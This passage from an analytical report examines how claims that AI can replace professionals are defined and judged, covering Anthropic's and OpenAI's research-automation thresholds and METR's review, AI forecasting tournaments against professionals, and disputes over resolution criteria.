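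Finally, the question needs a named substitute resolver. Litt might be unreachable in July 2028, and if another company buys ZeroPath, the creator may no longer know how many engineers it needs. Metaculus reserves the right to replace an unavailable council member, but naming the replacement when the question opens is fairer because forecasters then know whose judgment they may be predicting. The substitute could take over if the resolver hasn't posted a draft ruling within 30 days of the deadline.

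An AI resolver needs a backup too, because its developer may retire it. The criteria should say how to choose its successor and require whoever runs the resolver to publish the prompt and settings. Cotra reported that a payment problem had left Sol on its "Instant" setting for part of their conversation, while Fable was on "High" throughout. In a market with money at stake, the losing side would probably demand a rerun over a difference like that.

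## How do AI companies judge whether a model can replace their researchers?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to resolve whether AI can substitute for their own researchers. Anthropic's question came from a threshold in its safety rules, and OpenAI's came from a public target with a date. Each company wrote the criteria, held nearly all the evidence and announced the answer, so a promise not to trade on the question would hardly remove the conflict of interest.

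### An entry-level researcher who works remotely

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, bases the safeguards the company must have on what its models can do. Under an early version of its threshold for AI research, a model qualified if it could "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which roughly means faster gains from computing power and better methods combined.

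The first half defines the reference professional more clearly than most forecasting questions do, because it gives a rank and an employer and limits the job to remote work. But it's unclear whether an AI has "fully" automated the job if it needs the same weekly meeting with a manager that a junior researcher needs. "Fully" also has the same drawback as "every task", because one remaining duty is enough to resolve the question as NO.

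AI could speed up the whole company without replacing any junior researchers, or replace all of them and speed up the company very little because projects spend most of their time waiting for computers. Anthropic had used one threshold for both changes, but split it into two in March 2025. The threshold for automating an entry-level researcher became known as AI R&D-4.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were already in place. Without those safeguards, the company therefore needed evidence to rule the ability out, whereas most forecasting questions resolve NO by default if nobody proves YES.

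### Tests, then a survey

At first Anthropic relied on tests. Its original policy specified placeholder tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced these with evaluations it considered stronger. It also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. This makes a model look weaker than it is, which risks a false NO, although Anthropic thought the risk was low.

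Tests like these can rule out replacement only until models pass them. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 capability threshold. The company admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A survey that small could be unanimous even if many staff disagreed. If 17% of staff thought a model could replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would still have about a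 5% chance (0.83¹⁶) of including none of them.

In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at calibrating their answers to such surveys. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

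Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a model close to the threshold, because the most important precaution no longer depends on a disputed yes-or-no judgment. A forecasting question can't avoid that judgment, because someone eventually has to score it.

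### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff have also estimated how much AI speeds up their own work. *wunan's shortform* quotes a thread saying that one of the company's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, gave a median of 2x and a mean above 3x for heavy users. gentic.news describes a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that by October, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

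These figures come from different groups answering different questions, so they can't be read as a single series. Someone replying in wunan's thread found the earlier estimate hard to believe, because a METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

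Even accurate answers wouldn't measure how fast the company's research moves. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which staff work for 50 and wait for training runs for the other 50. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, their part shrinks to about 4 days and the project takes 54, so research moves only 1.85 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the project would still take 50 days because of the training runs, so research would move only twice as fast.

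### From replacing a researcher to doubling progress

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the ruling on Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a rewritten policy. The new wording for AI research described AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The two can differ greatly, as the 100-day project shows.

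Anthropic most likely moved away from the entry-level researcher threshold because, as it had just said, ruling out replacement had become a matter of opinion. A rate of progress can at least be estimated from test scores, without agreement on what "fully automate" means. The new threshold also covers a company that doubles its rate of progress while every researcher keeps their job, which is probably closer to what worries people about AI building AI. But it no longer tests whether AI can replace researchers, so it is a poor proxy for forecasters who care about researchers' jobs.

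The first serious outside check of the new threshold came on 5 November 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold speedup (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

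To meet the threshold, AI itself has to double the pace of progress. If the pace is 2.0 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied progress by 2.0 / 1.2, or about 1.7. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 3.0 / 1.4, or about 2.1, which would cross the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, whereas METR compared the present with a later period. If progress in that later period was 1.3 times as fast as in 2018–2024, a further 1.9-fold acceleration would make current progress about 2.5 times as fast as in 2018–2024. METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

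People who have read the same documents can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as writing that from her reading of the report and the policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's report by saying that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis within weeks, including where Anthropic stands against the policy.

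McCandlish also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So a company may still need its researchers even if AI has nearly doubled its progress, or more than doubled it.

### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, which comes closer to measuring substitution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way to show the public how much of AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human in the loop.

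Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That figure depends on the line between AL3 and AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 a person gives the AI a broad instruction and oversees the work, but the AI can do most of it alone. Anthropic says Claude "leads" when it works at AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it had reached AL5.

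"Leads" overstates the AI's role at AL4. The person who leads a project usually decides what it is for, but at AL4 a human writes the prompt and watches the work. If a partner at Dana Whitlock's firm told her to "do the builder's year-end" and checked the result, she would be working at AL4. Nobody would say that she leads the firm's accounting, but most people would say that she does the builder's accounts, and doing the accounts is what matters for substitution.

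Anthropic's own models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. Suppose Claude really led 18% of the work in August, and the rater recognised 90% of that but also mistakenly rated 12% of the rest AL4. The index would show 0.18 × 0.90 + 0.82 × 0.12, or 26%. But the same rater would have reported about 12% in February even if Claude had led nothing, whereas Anthropic reported under 1%. If the company rated both months in the same way, errors on that scale are unlikely, and the steep rise is better supported than the exact level.

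The rise could still be misleading. As AI does more of each task, more of the work is near the line between AL3 and AL4, where raters make more mistakes. Staff may also have started to record agents' work more thoroughly than what they do by hand. Someone outside Anthropic could test this by rating a few hundred records without knowing the month or the model's rating.

The starting point varies between news reports. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. That is consistent with less than 1% in February, but a question about how many times the index has grown would need to specify the starting month, because small differences in such a low starting value greatly change the multiple.

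### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two targets: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached the first target "according to our measurements". The company used "research intern" to mean a system that does well-defined research work "under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

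The only human in this definition is a skilled researcher, not an intern, and the researcher serves only to measure how long the tasks are. Nobody has to compare the quality of the system's work with a person's. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed one three-day task in ten would arguably qualify.

The measurements describe how OpenAI's research staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily use came to more than $600 at public prices, and one in ten researchers used over $7,000 worth a day. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure counts running time, so an agent left on for 24 hours adds three workdays whether it solved a hard problem or made no progress. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted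 that its computing power had grown too.

Success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. It counted only tasks with a clear outcome. If 50 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and agents succeed at 40 of those, the reported rate is 80%, but the rate for all 100 could be from 40% to 90%.

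Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, they succeeded without intervention at fewer than 30%. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because "under human direction" allows any amount of help. Human interns need help too, and it would be useful to know how often they need it on the same tasks. But four to eight hours is well short of "a few days", and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

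The best evidence of actual substitution in the post is that researchers were asking fewer questions in one of the main channels where colleagues provide technical support, and that one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because attendance fell. Agents seem to have taken over a task that people used to do for each other. The team's members moved on to improving other systems, so no job disappeared.

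Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Both criticisms are right, although OpenAI did publish the figure on interventions, which is the most awkward number in the post and would have been the easiest to leave out.

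### The definitions compared

| | Anthropic's entry-level threshold | Anthropic's doubling threshold | "Leads" (AL4) | OpenAI's research intern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which task? | The whole job | None; overall AI progress | Each piece of AI research work | Well-defined tasks, up to a few days long |
| Which human? | Entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | None; progress in 2018–2024 is the baseline | None | Skilled researcher, only to measure time |
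| How much supervision? | "Fully automate", otherwise unspecified | Any | A high-level prompt, then a human supervises | Human direction, without a limit |
| Who measures? | Anthropic, with tests and a staff survey | Anthropic | Anthropic's models | OpenAI, partly with an AI classifier |
| Who checks? | METR, afterwards | METR, with redactions | Outside evaluators, planned | Nobody named in the announcement |

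Only the first definition describes replacing a person, and Anthropic moved away from it. A system could meet the other three while the company employed as many researchers as before. OpenAI could also meet its next target without employing fewer researchers, since the automated researcher planned for 2028 is to work under human supervision, and people may still choose what it works on.

### What staff can see, and what they would like to be true

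Anthropic argues for using evidence from inside companies because public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Outsiders don't see the failed runs, how often someone had to rescue an agent, or the newest models. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7x in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that the company hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. The Georgetown University report *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, also considers existing benchmarks insufficient for tracking automated AI research, and criticizes the fact that the public depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

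The obvious argument against relying on the companies' own judgments is that they have an interest in the answer. Crossing a threshold in a safety policy brings burdensome duties, so a company may prefer NO. Reaching an announced target impresses customers and investors, so a company may prefer YES. Anthropic has reasons to prefer either answer, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". The duties in the safety policy would encourage such an understatement, though the finding doesn't prove a motive.

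Interest can also conflict with caution inside one company. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend OpenAI announced its intern, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

Giving outsiders access solves only part of the problem. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and computing credits. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. That is a reasonable defence, but a resolver still has to rely on METR's judgment instead of evidence, and METR itself was significantly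 uncertain about how to interpret what it saw.

### What an outside forecaster could depend on

It is safe to make a question depend on whether a company publishes a particular number under a definition that already exists. Anthropic plans to report its index regularly, so a question could read:

> This question resolves YES if Anthropic reports that Claude performed at least 50% of Anthropic's AI research and development at level AL4 or above in any month up to December 2027. The report must appear by 31 March 2028 and use the definition of AL4 that Anthropic used in September 2026. If Anthropic changes the definition or the rating method, figures count only if Anthropic also reports them under the old one. If no figure reaches 50% and Anthropic publishes no comparable figure for any month after June 2027, the question is annulled.

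Forecasters on this question would be predicting what a company says about itself, and the headline should make that clear. A writer who wants an independent check can require that one of the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed re-rate a random sample of the records and publish the result, even if the records stay secret.

A question can also use one of METR's estimates, as long as it specifies which one. The same report gives both "about twice" and 1.9x, so with a threshold of 2x, the first might resolve YES and the second would resolve NO. The criteria should also state whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part due to AI.

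"Will Anthropic's AI cross its AI R&D threshold?" is a much riskier question. Anthropic worded that threshold in four ways between October 2024 and April 2026, and in November Cotra thought a model had crossed it when the company had not yet published its own verdict. A question writer has to quote the wording in full and specify whose verdict counts. A question about OpenAI's March 2028 target needs even more work, because OpenAI could choose its measurements in the same week it declares success. The question writer could instead fix the tasks now, require a set success rate without human intervention, and have researchers from outside the company grade the results.

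## How have claims that AI matches professional forecasters been judged?

Anyone can score a forecaster, human or AI, by comparing the probabilities they gave with what happened, without access to a company's records. Some people forecast for a living, so forecasting is a good profession for seeing how much we can learn from a score about whether AI can substitute for a human professional.

### Better than which humans?

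In April 2021 Metaculus (2021) asked when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. The community's median date moved from August 2030 with 166 forecasters to September 2031 with 183. The title doesn't specify whether "humans" means the average user, a paid professional or the median of everybody's forecasts, which usually beats nearly everyone who contributed to it. It also doesn't specify whether the AI may look at the human forecasts first, which would let it copy them and improve on them slightly.

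A Manifold market, *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log*, sets a more specific test. The AI has to achieve a lower log loss than the Metaculus community on questions that resolve within a year. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the forecaster gives a lower probability to what actually happens. The market's creator did not rule out looking at the community's forecast until a trader asked about it. Another trader noted that people on Metaculus will use AI, so the AI might have to beat a crowd that already uses its advice.

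### The "superhuman" bot of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine in *AI forecasting bots incoming*. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons an event might or might not happen, and estimate its probability. The Center claimed that the bot performed better than experienced forecasters and about as well as crowds of them, and called it "superhuman" in the same sense that those crowds are.

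The evidence was a test on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The bot was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

To make the test fair, the Center allowed the bot to read only articles published before a cutoff date. A reader checked this by searching for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024, and one test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. Another reader pointed out that even unedited old articles can leak the answer, because search engines tend to give higher rankings to articles that turned out to be right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes such leaks as one of two general problems with these tests. The other is that a good result on past questions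 may not carry over to real forecasting.

The choice of questions mattered too. Danny Halawi, who had built a forecasting system, ran the Center's code on 324 other questions. He used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the bot's score was about halfway between that and the crowd's.

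FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objected to how the Center and others had made the comparison. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and declared the conflict of interest. It argued, among other things, that accuracy is a poor measure because it gives a 51% forecast the same credit as a 99% one. Metaculus' review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot's raw forecasts had a slightly worse Brier score than the crowd's, 0.0999 against 0.0952. The bot reached 0.0934 only after a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd.

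Another paper that FutureSearch examined counted two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so by this definition it was equivalent to someone who always says 50%, which earns a score of 0.25. A question about whether AI "matches" professionals therefore needs to define the largest score gap that counts as a match.

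FutureSearch proposed that a superhuman forecaster should consistently beat the crowd on a large random sample of questions from a good platform. A reader thought this was too strict, since the crowd is better than almost any person in it. FutureSearch replied that a few people do about as well as the crowd, and that the comparison came from the papers themselves. That is a fair answer to the Center, but a writer asking about substitution should compare the AI with professionals, because a client would otherwise hire them.

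A test that scores each question separately can also miss mistakes that a client would notice at once. One reader asked FiveThirtyNine for the chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, before 2040 and before 2050. It answered 35%, 30% and 30%. These can't all be right, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040.

### Five rounds against professionals

A member of the Metaculus team invited the Center to enter its bot in a tournament and offered to pay for the computing. Metaculus had started the tournament series in July 2024 and now calls it FutureEval. Bots forecast events that haven't happened yet, so there are no answers to leak. Ten paid professionals forecast about a hundred of the same questions, and neither side can see the other's forecasts.

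Metaculus picks a team of bots by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compares the bot team with the professional team on the questions both answered. It does this because choosing the best bot after the results are in would favour lucky bots. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. For example, when the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22, if the event happens, and 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or +47, if it doesn't.

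Related questions should also each count for less, because a team that gets one right will probably get the others right too, and one lucky guess about a basketball championship could then decide the tournament. Metaculus' original method gives each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂(N+1)/(N+1). Three questions about whether a figure will pass 0, 1 and 2 then count as 1.5 questions, and 64 questions about which team will win the championship count as about six.

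The bot teams have had these average scores:

| Round | Bots' score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 on yes-or-no questions means that the bots typically assigned about 18% less probability to what actually happened than the professionals did. A score of −1.25 means they assigned about 1% less. The first four rounds showed no clear improvement, so a forecaster who extrapolated from them would have been far off on the fifth round's score.

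The professionals still had the better average score in the last round, but their lead was smaller than the margin of error. They did better on 64% of the questions, though the bots won many of theirs by wider margins. If the criteria had counted questions won instead of averaging the scores, the professionals would have clearly won with the same forecasts.

A strict criterion based on this method might read:

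> This question resolves YES if an AI system or team of systems scores higher than a team of at least ten professional forecasters on at least 90 questions that both answered before the outcomes were known. The organisers must choose the AI without using its results on those questions. Neither side may see the other's forecasts, or any community forecast or market price for the same question, until forecasting closes. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores must lie entirely above zero.

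The 2026 round fails this criterion because the interval includes zero. If the question is whether AI *matches* professionals, the last sentence could instead require the lower end of the interval to be above −5. The same result would then narrowly pass, but it would fail with a threshold of −3. Finding no significant difference isn't enough by itself, because a tournament with only ten questions would probably not find one even between a professional and a mediocre bot.

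For a question about substitution, "matches" is a better criterion than "outperforms." Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable and people are already close to the limit of what can be forecast. If they are right, a question that requires AI to outperform people would resolve NO even if clients no longer had any reason to hire a human forecaster.

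Even with a good score, small differences take a long time to prove. Based on the spread of scores in the 2026 round, Metaculus would need about 650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of confirming a two-point lead for the bots. That would take six or seven rounds, and developers would have replaced the models several times by then.

A much looser Metaculus question, *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030*, is still open. It had a 98% chance of YES in July 2026, and one of the reasons listed there is that a single AI victory is enough. If the bot team counts as an AI system and its true score stays at −1.25, it would still have about a 25% chance of winning any one round by luck, and a 76% chance of winning at least one of the next five.

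### The Cup, the profits and the benchmark

On 5 September 2026 an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang developed the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%.

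The Cup wouldn't satisfy the strict criterion. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, nobody chose the winner in advance, and entrants earn more points the longer they are close to the answer, which suits a program that can update every forecast daily. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though Preseen's bot had come third in the spring Cup.

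A high placing can also overstate how well a bot did, because most entrants skip many of the questions. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, which put it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the market's history. FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and one of its founders told Scott Alexander that the company was also beating the stock market by 25%.

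Profits show that the trader beat the market prices, but a trader chooses which questions to bet on, and no professional has to answer the same ones. Speed can matter as much as judgment. Alexander notes that a person may need several hours to find and study one mispriced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds a week. Luck is also hard to rule out. Someone with no skill who starts with $35 and bets at fair odds has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of reaching $1.94 million, so if a million people tried, up to 18 might succeed. Preseen's tournament results make luck an unlikely explanation here, but to check, a resolver would need a list of every bet, including those from any accounts that lost money.

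In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated test. About half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters can be shown the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the scores with those prices. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than they would have by repeating the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it.

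This doesn't refute the claim of parity, because the superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the price either. But two forecasters who both stay close to the price will get similar scores even if one is much better at research. Stewart writes in *Ben Stewart's Quick takes* that he was excited about AI reaching parity until he realised that the top models could see the crowd's forecast. A client whose question no market covers won't have a price to give the models.

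In July, Alexander judged that the best bots and the best people were "too close to clearly tell apart", with the bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. He based this on Metaculus' trends, the Cup and conversations with founders and forecasters. He also asked two AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's gave 7% and Preseen's 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could share the same mistake, and nobody will know whether any of them was well calibrated until 2040.

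He went further in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. He cites ForecastBench and the Cup. He is probably right about "equals", but neither example meets the strict criterion, and humans narrowly won the one comparison that comes close.

### What the score leaves open

The result of the 2026 round depends on whether bots are compared with individual professionals or with a team of them. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions, two bots finished ahead of one of the ten professionals, and the other nine professionals beat every bot. Against the professionals' team, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The individual ranking is more relevant to a company that employs one forecaster, and the team comparison to one that buys forecasts from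 a panel.

"AI" needs to be defined just as precisely. Metaculus also tests models with a standard prompt and a supply of news, but without the elaborate harnesses that start-ups build. In May 2026 the best of these models trailed the professionals by about 16 points, and Metaculus expected them to catch up around June 2027. A question that didn't specify the harness could have been off by more than a year.

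An employer may prefer an AI forecaster before it is as good as a human one, as at Dana Whitlock's firm, because the AI is so much cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander's forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. At those prices, fifty forecasts would cost a client over $500,000 from the superforecasters and $400 from the AI. Few clients would pay the difference for a gain in accuracy that Metaculus did not detect with 99 questions.

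Professional forecasters use AI too. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If the resolution criteria let professionals use AI, each improvement in the AI also makes the professionals it is compared with more accurate.

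Tournaments also leave out much of the work a client pays for. Metaculus writes the questions and fixes the criteria before anybody forecasts. A client's question is usually vaguer, such as whether a project to end the common cold will work, and the forecaster has to find out whether that means fewer colds in total or fewer people who catch one. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the co-founder of the AI company Mantic says the most advanced systems can already write their own questions, but no tournament has tested whether these are the questions a client needed.

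Even when a forecast is good, somebody has to persuade the client to believe it. Alexander asked the same two systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement has funded. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at and didn't change his mind. He may well be right, since both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

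Clients often care most about questions that can't be scored soon. The Cup runs for four months, while a government may want to know about the next twenty years, or how outcomes would differ if it passed a law. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters. Good scores on short-term questions are some evidence about performance on long-term ones, but nobody has measured how strong that evidence is.

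FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, still employs the superforecaster Tom Liptay. Its co-founder says Liptay knows that the systems will surpass him and that "he's not secure in his job" in the medium term.

### Professions without a score

Most professions have no equivalent of the Brier score. Whitlock's accounts don't turn out to be true or false on a fixed date, so someone has to grade them. In GDPval, expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Such disagreement adds noise, so a test of accountants would need more cases than a forecasting tournament to detect the same difference in quality.

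The rest of Metaculus' method doesn't depend on the score. A tester can give an AI and a group of accountants the same new clients, keep each side's work hidden from the other, and choose which AI to test by its results on other clients. The tester can also decide in advance how much worse the AI's work can be and still count as a match. These precautions would have made the Center for AI Safety's test much better, even with its crude measure of accuracy.

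Many professions also include some forecasting. Accountants estimate next year's tax bill, lawyers advise on the chance of winning a case, and engineers predict what a bridge will cost. A question writer could collect such estimates from professionals and an AI before the outcomes are known, then score them like any other forecasts. This test would cost little and its results would be hard to dispute, but it would give too much weight to the parts of the job that produce numbers. For example, an AI could predict a builder's tax bill accurately from last year's figures without asking him about the invoices in his van.

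## How are criteria disputed or gamed once something depends on them?

Most professional work leaves more room for dispute than an estimate of next year's tax bill, which can be checked once the bill arrives. People look harder for gaps in the criteria when money, a reputation or a company's obligations depend on the answer. They have found them in the wording, late clarifications, the sources that criteria rely on and how resolvers decide.

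### Wording: four tasks from 2016

People can disagree about criteria even when nobody has bet on them. The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* asked experts in 2016 when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, and AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives the exact wording of each. In February 2023 a researcher judged that AI had managed ten of them, about as many as the experts had expected. Based on these rulings, the experts' average Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Readers questioned at least seven of the rulings, including those on sorting, Python, transcription and translation.

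To pass the sorting task, a system had to learn to sort lists much longer than any in its training data, without being given the form of the solution. The researcher counted as a pass a method that sorted up to a billion numbers more than three times as fast as a standard routine. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that the task required a certain type of neural network, and that language models didn't qualify. He later deferred to the researcher, whose example wasn't a language model, but nobody else had checked the reasoning. The quoted result measures speed, so it doesn't show that a system learned to sort.

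The Python task was to write code for a simple algorithm like quicksort when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. OpenAI's Codex had trained on public code that included quicksort, so it fails if "given" covers training data. The researcher thought the word covered only what the user supplies at the time, which would mean Codex passes. But there would be little point in supplying examples of quicksort to a system already trained on it, so the stricter reading is probably closer to the intended meaning.

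The transcription task called for software that copes with varied accents and background noise "as well as a typical human can". Scott Alexander planned to mark it as not met because software still lagged behind the best human transcribers, but withdrew the objection when he realised he had misremembered the clause. Another reader tried OpenAI's Whisper on a noisy recording and thought it did worse than a typical person, so some doubt remained.

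For translation, AI had to match a fluent but untrained bilingual person on most types of text and in most popular languages. Alexander thought it had, after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. The researcher ruled that it hadn't, after asking three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better than AI. Neither Alexander nor the researcher had tested most popular languages.

The researcher rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%. A task with a 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the experts' total if AI has managed it and 0.01 if it hasn't. Changing the ruling on one such task therefore moves the average over 32 tasks by 0.80 / 32, or 0.025. A task with a 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way.

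| Task | Ruling | Experts' forecast | Average score if the ruling changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Met | 50% | 0.21 |
| Python | Met | 10% | 0.19 |
| Transcription | Met | 10% | 0.19 |
| Translation | Not met | 10% | 0.24 |

Under the strictest ruling on all four tasks, AI would get seven of the 32 and the experts would score 0.16. Under the most generous, AI would get eleven and the experts would score 0.24, barely better than if they had answered 50% throughout. The argument about sorting took some effort to settle but could not have affected the score.

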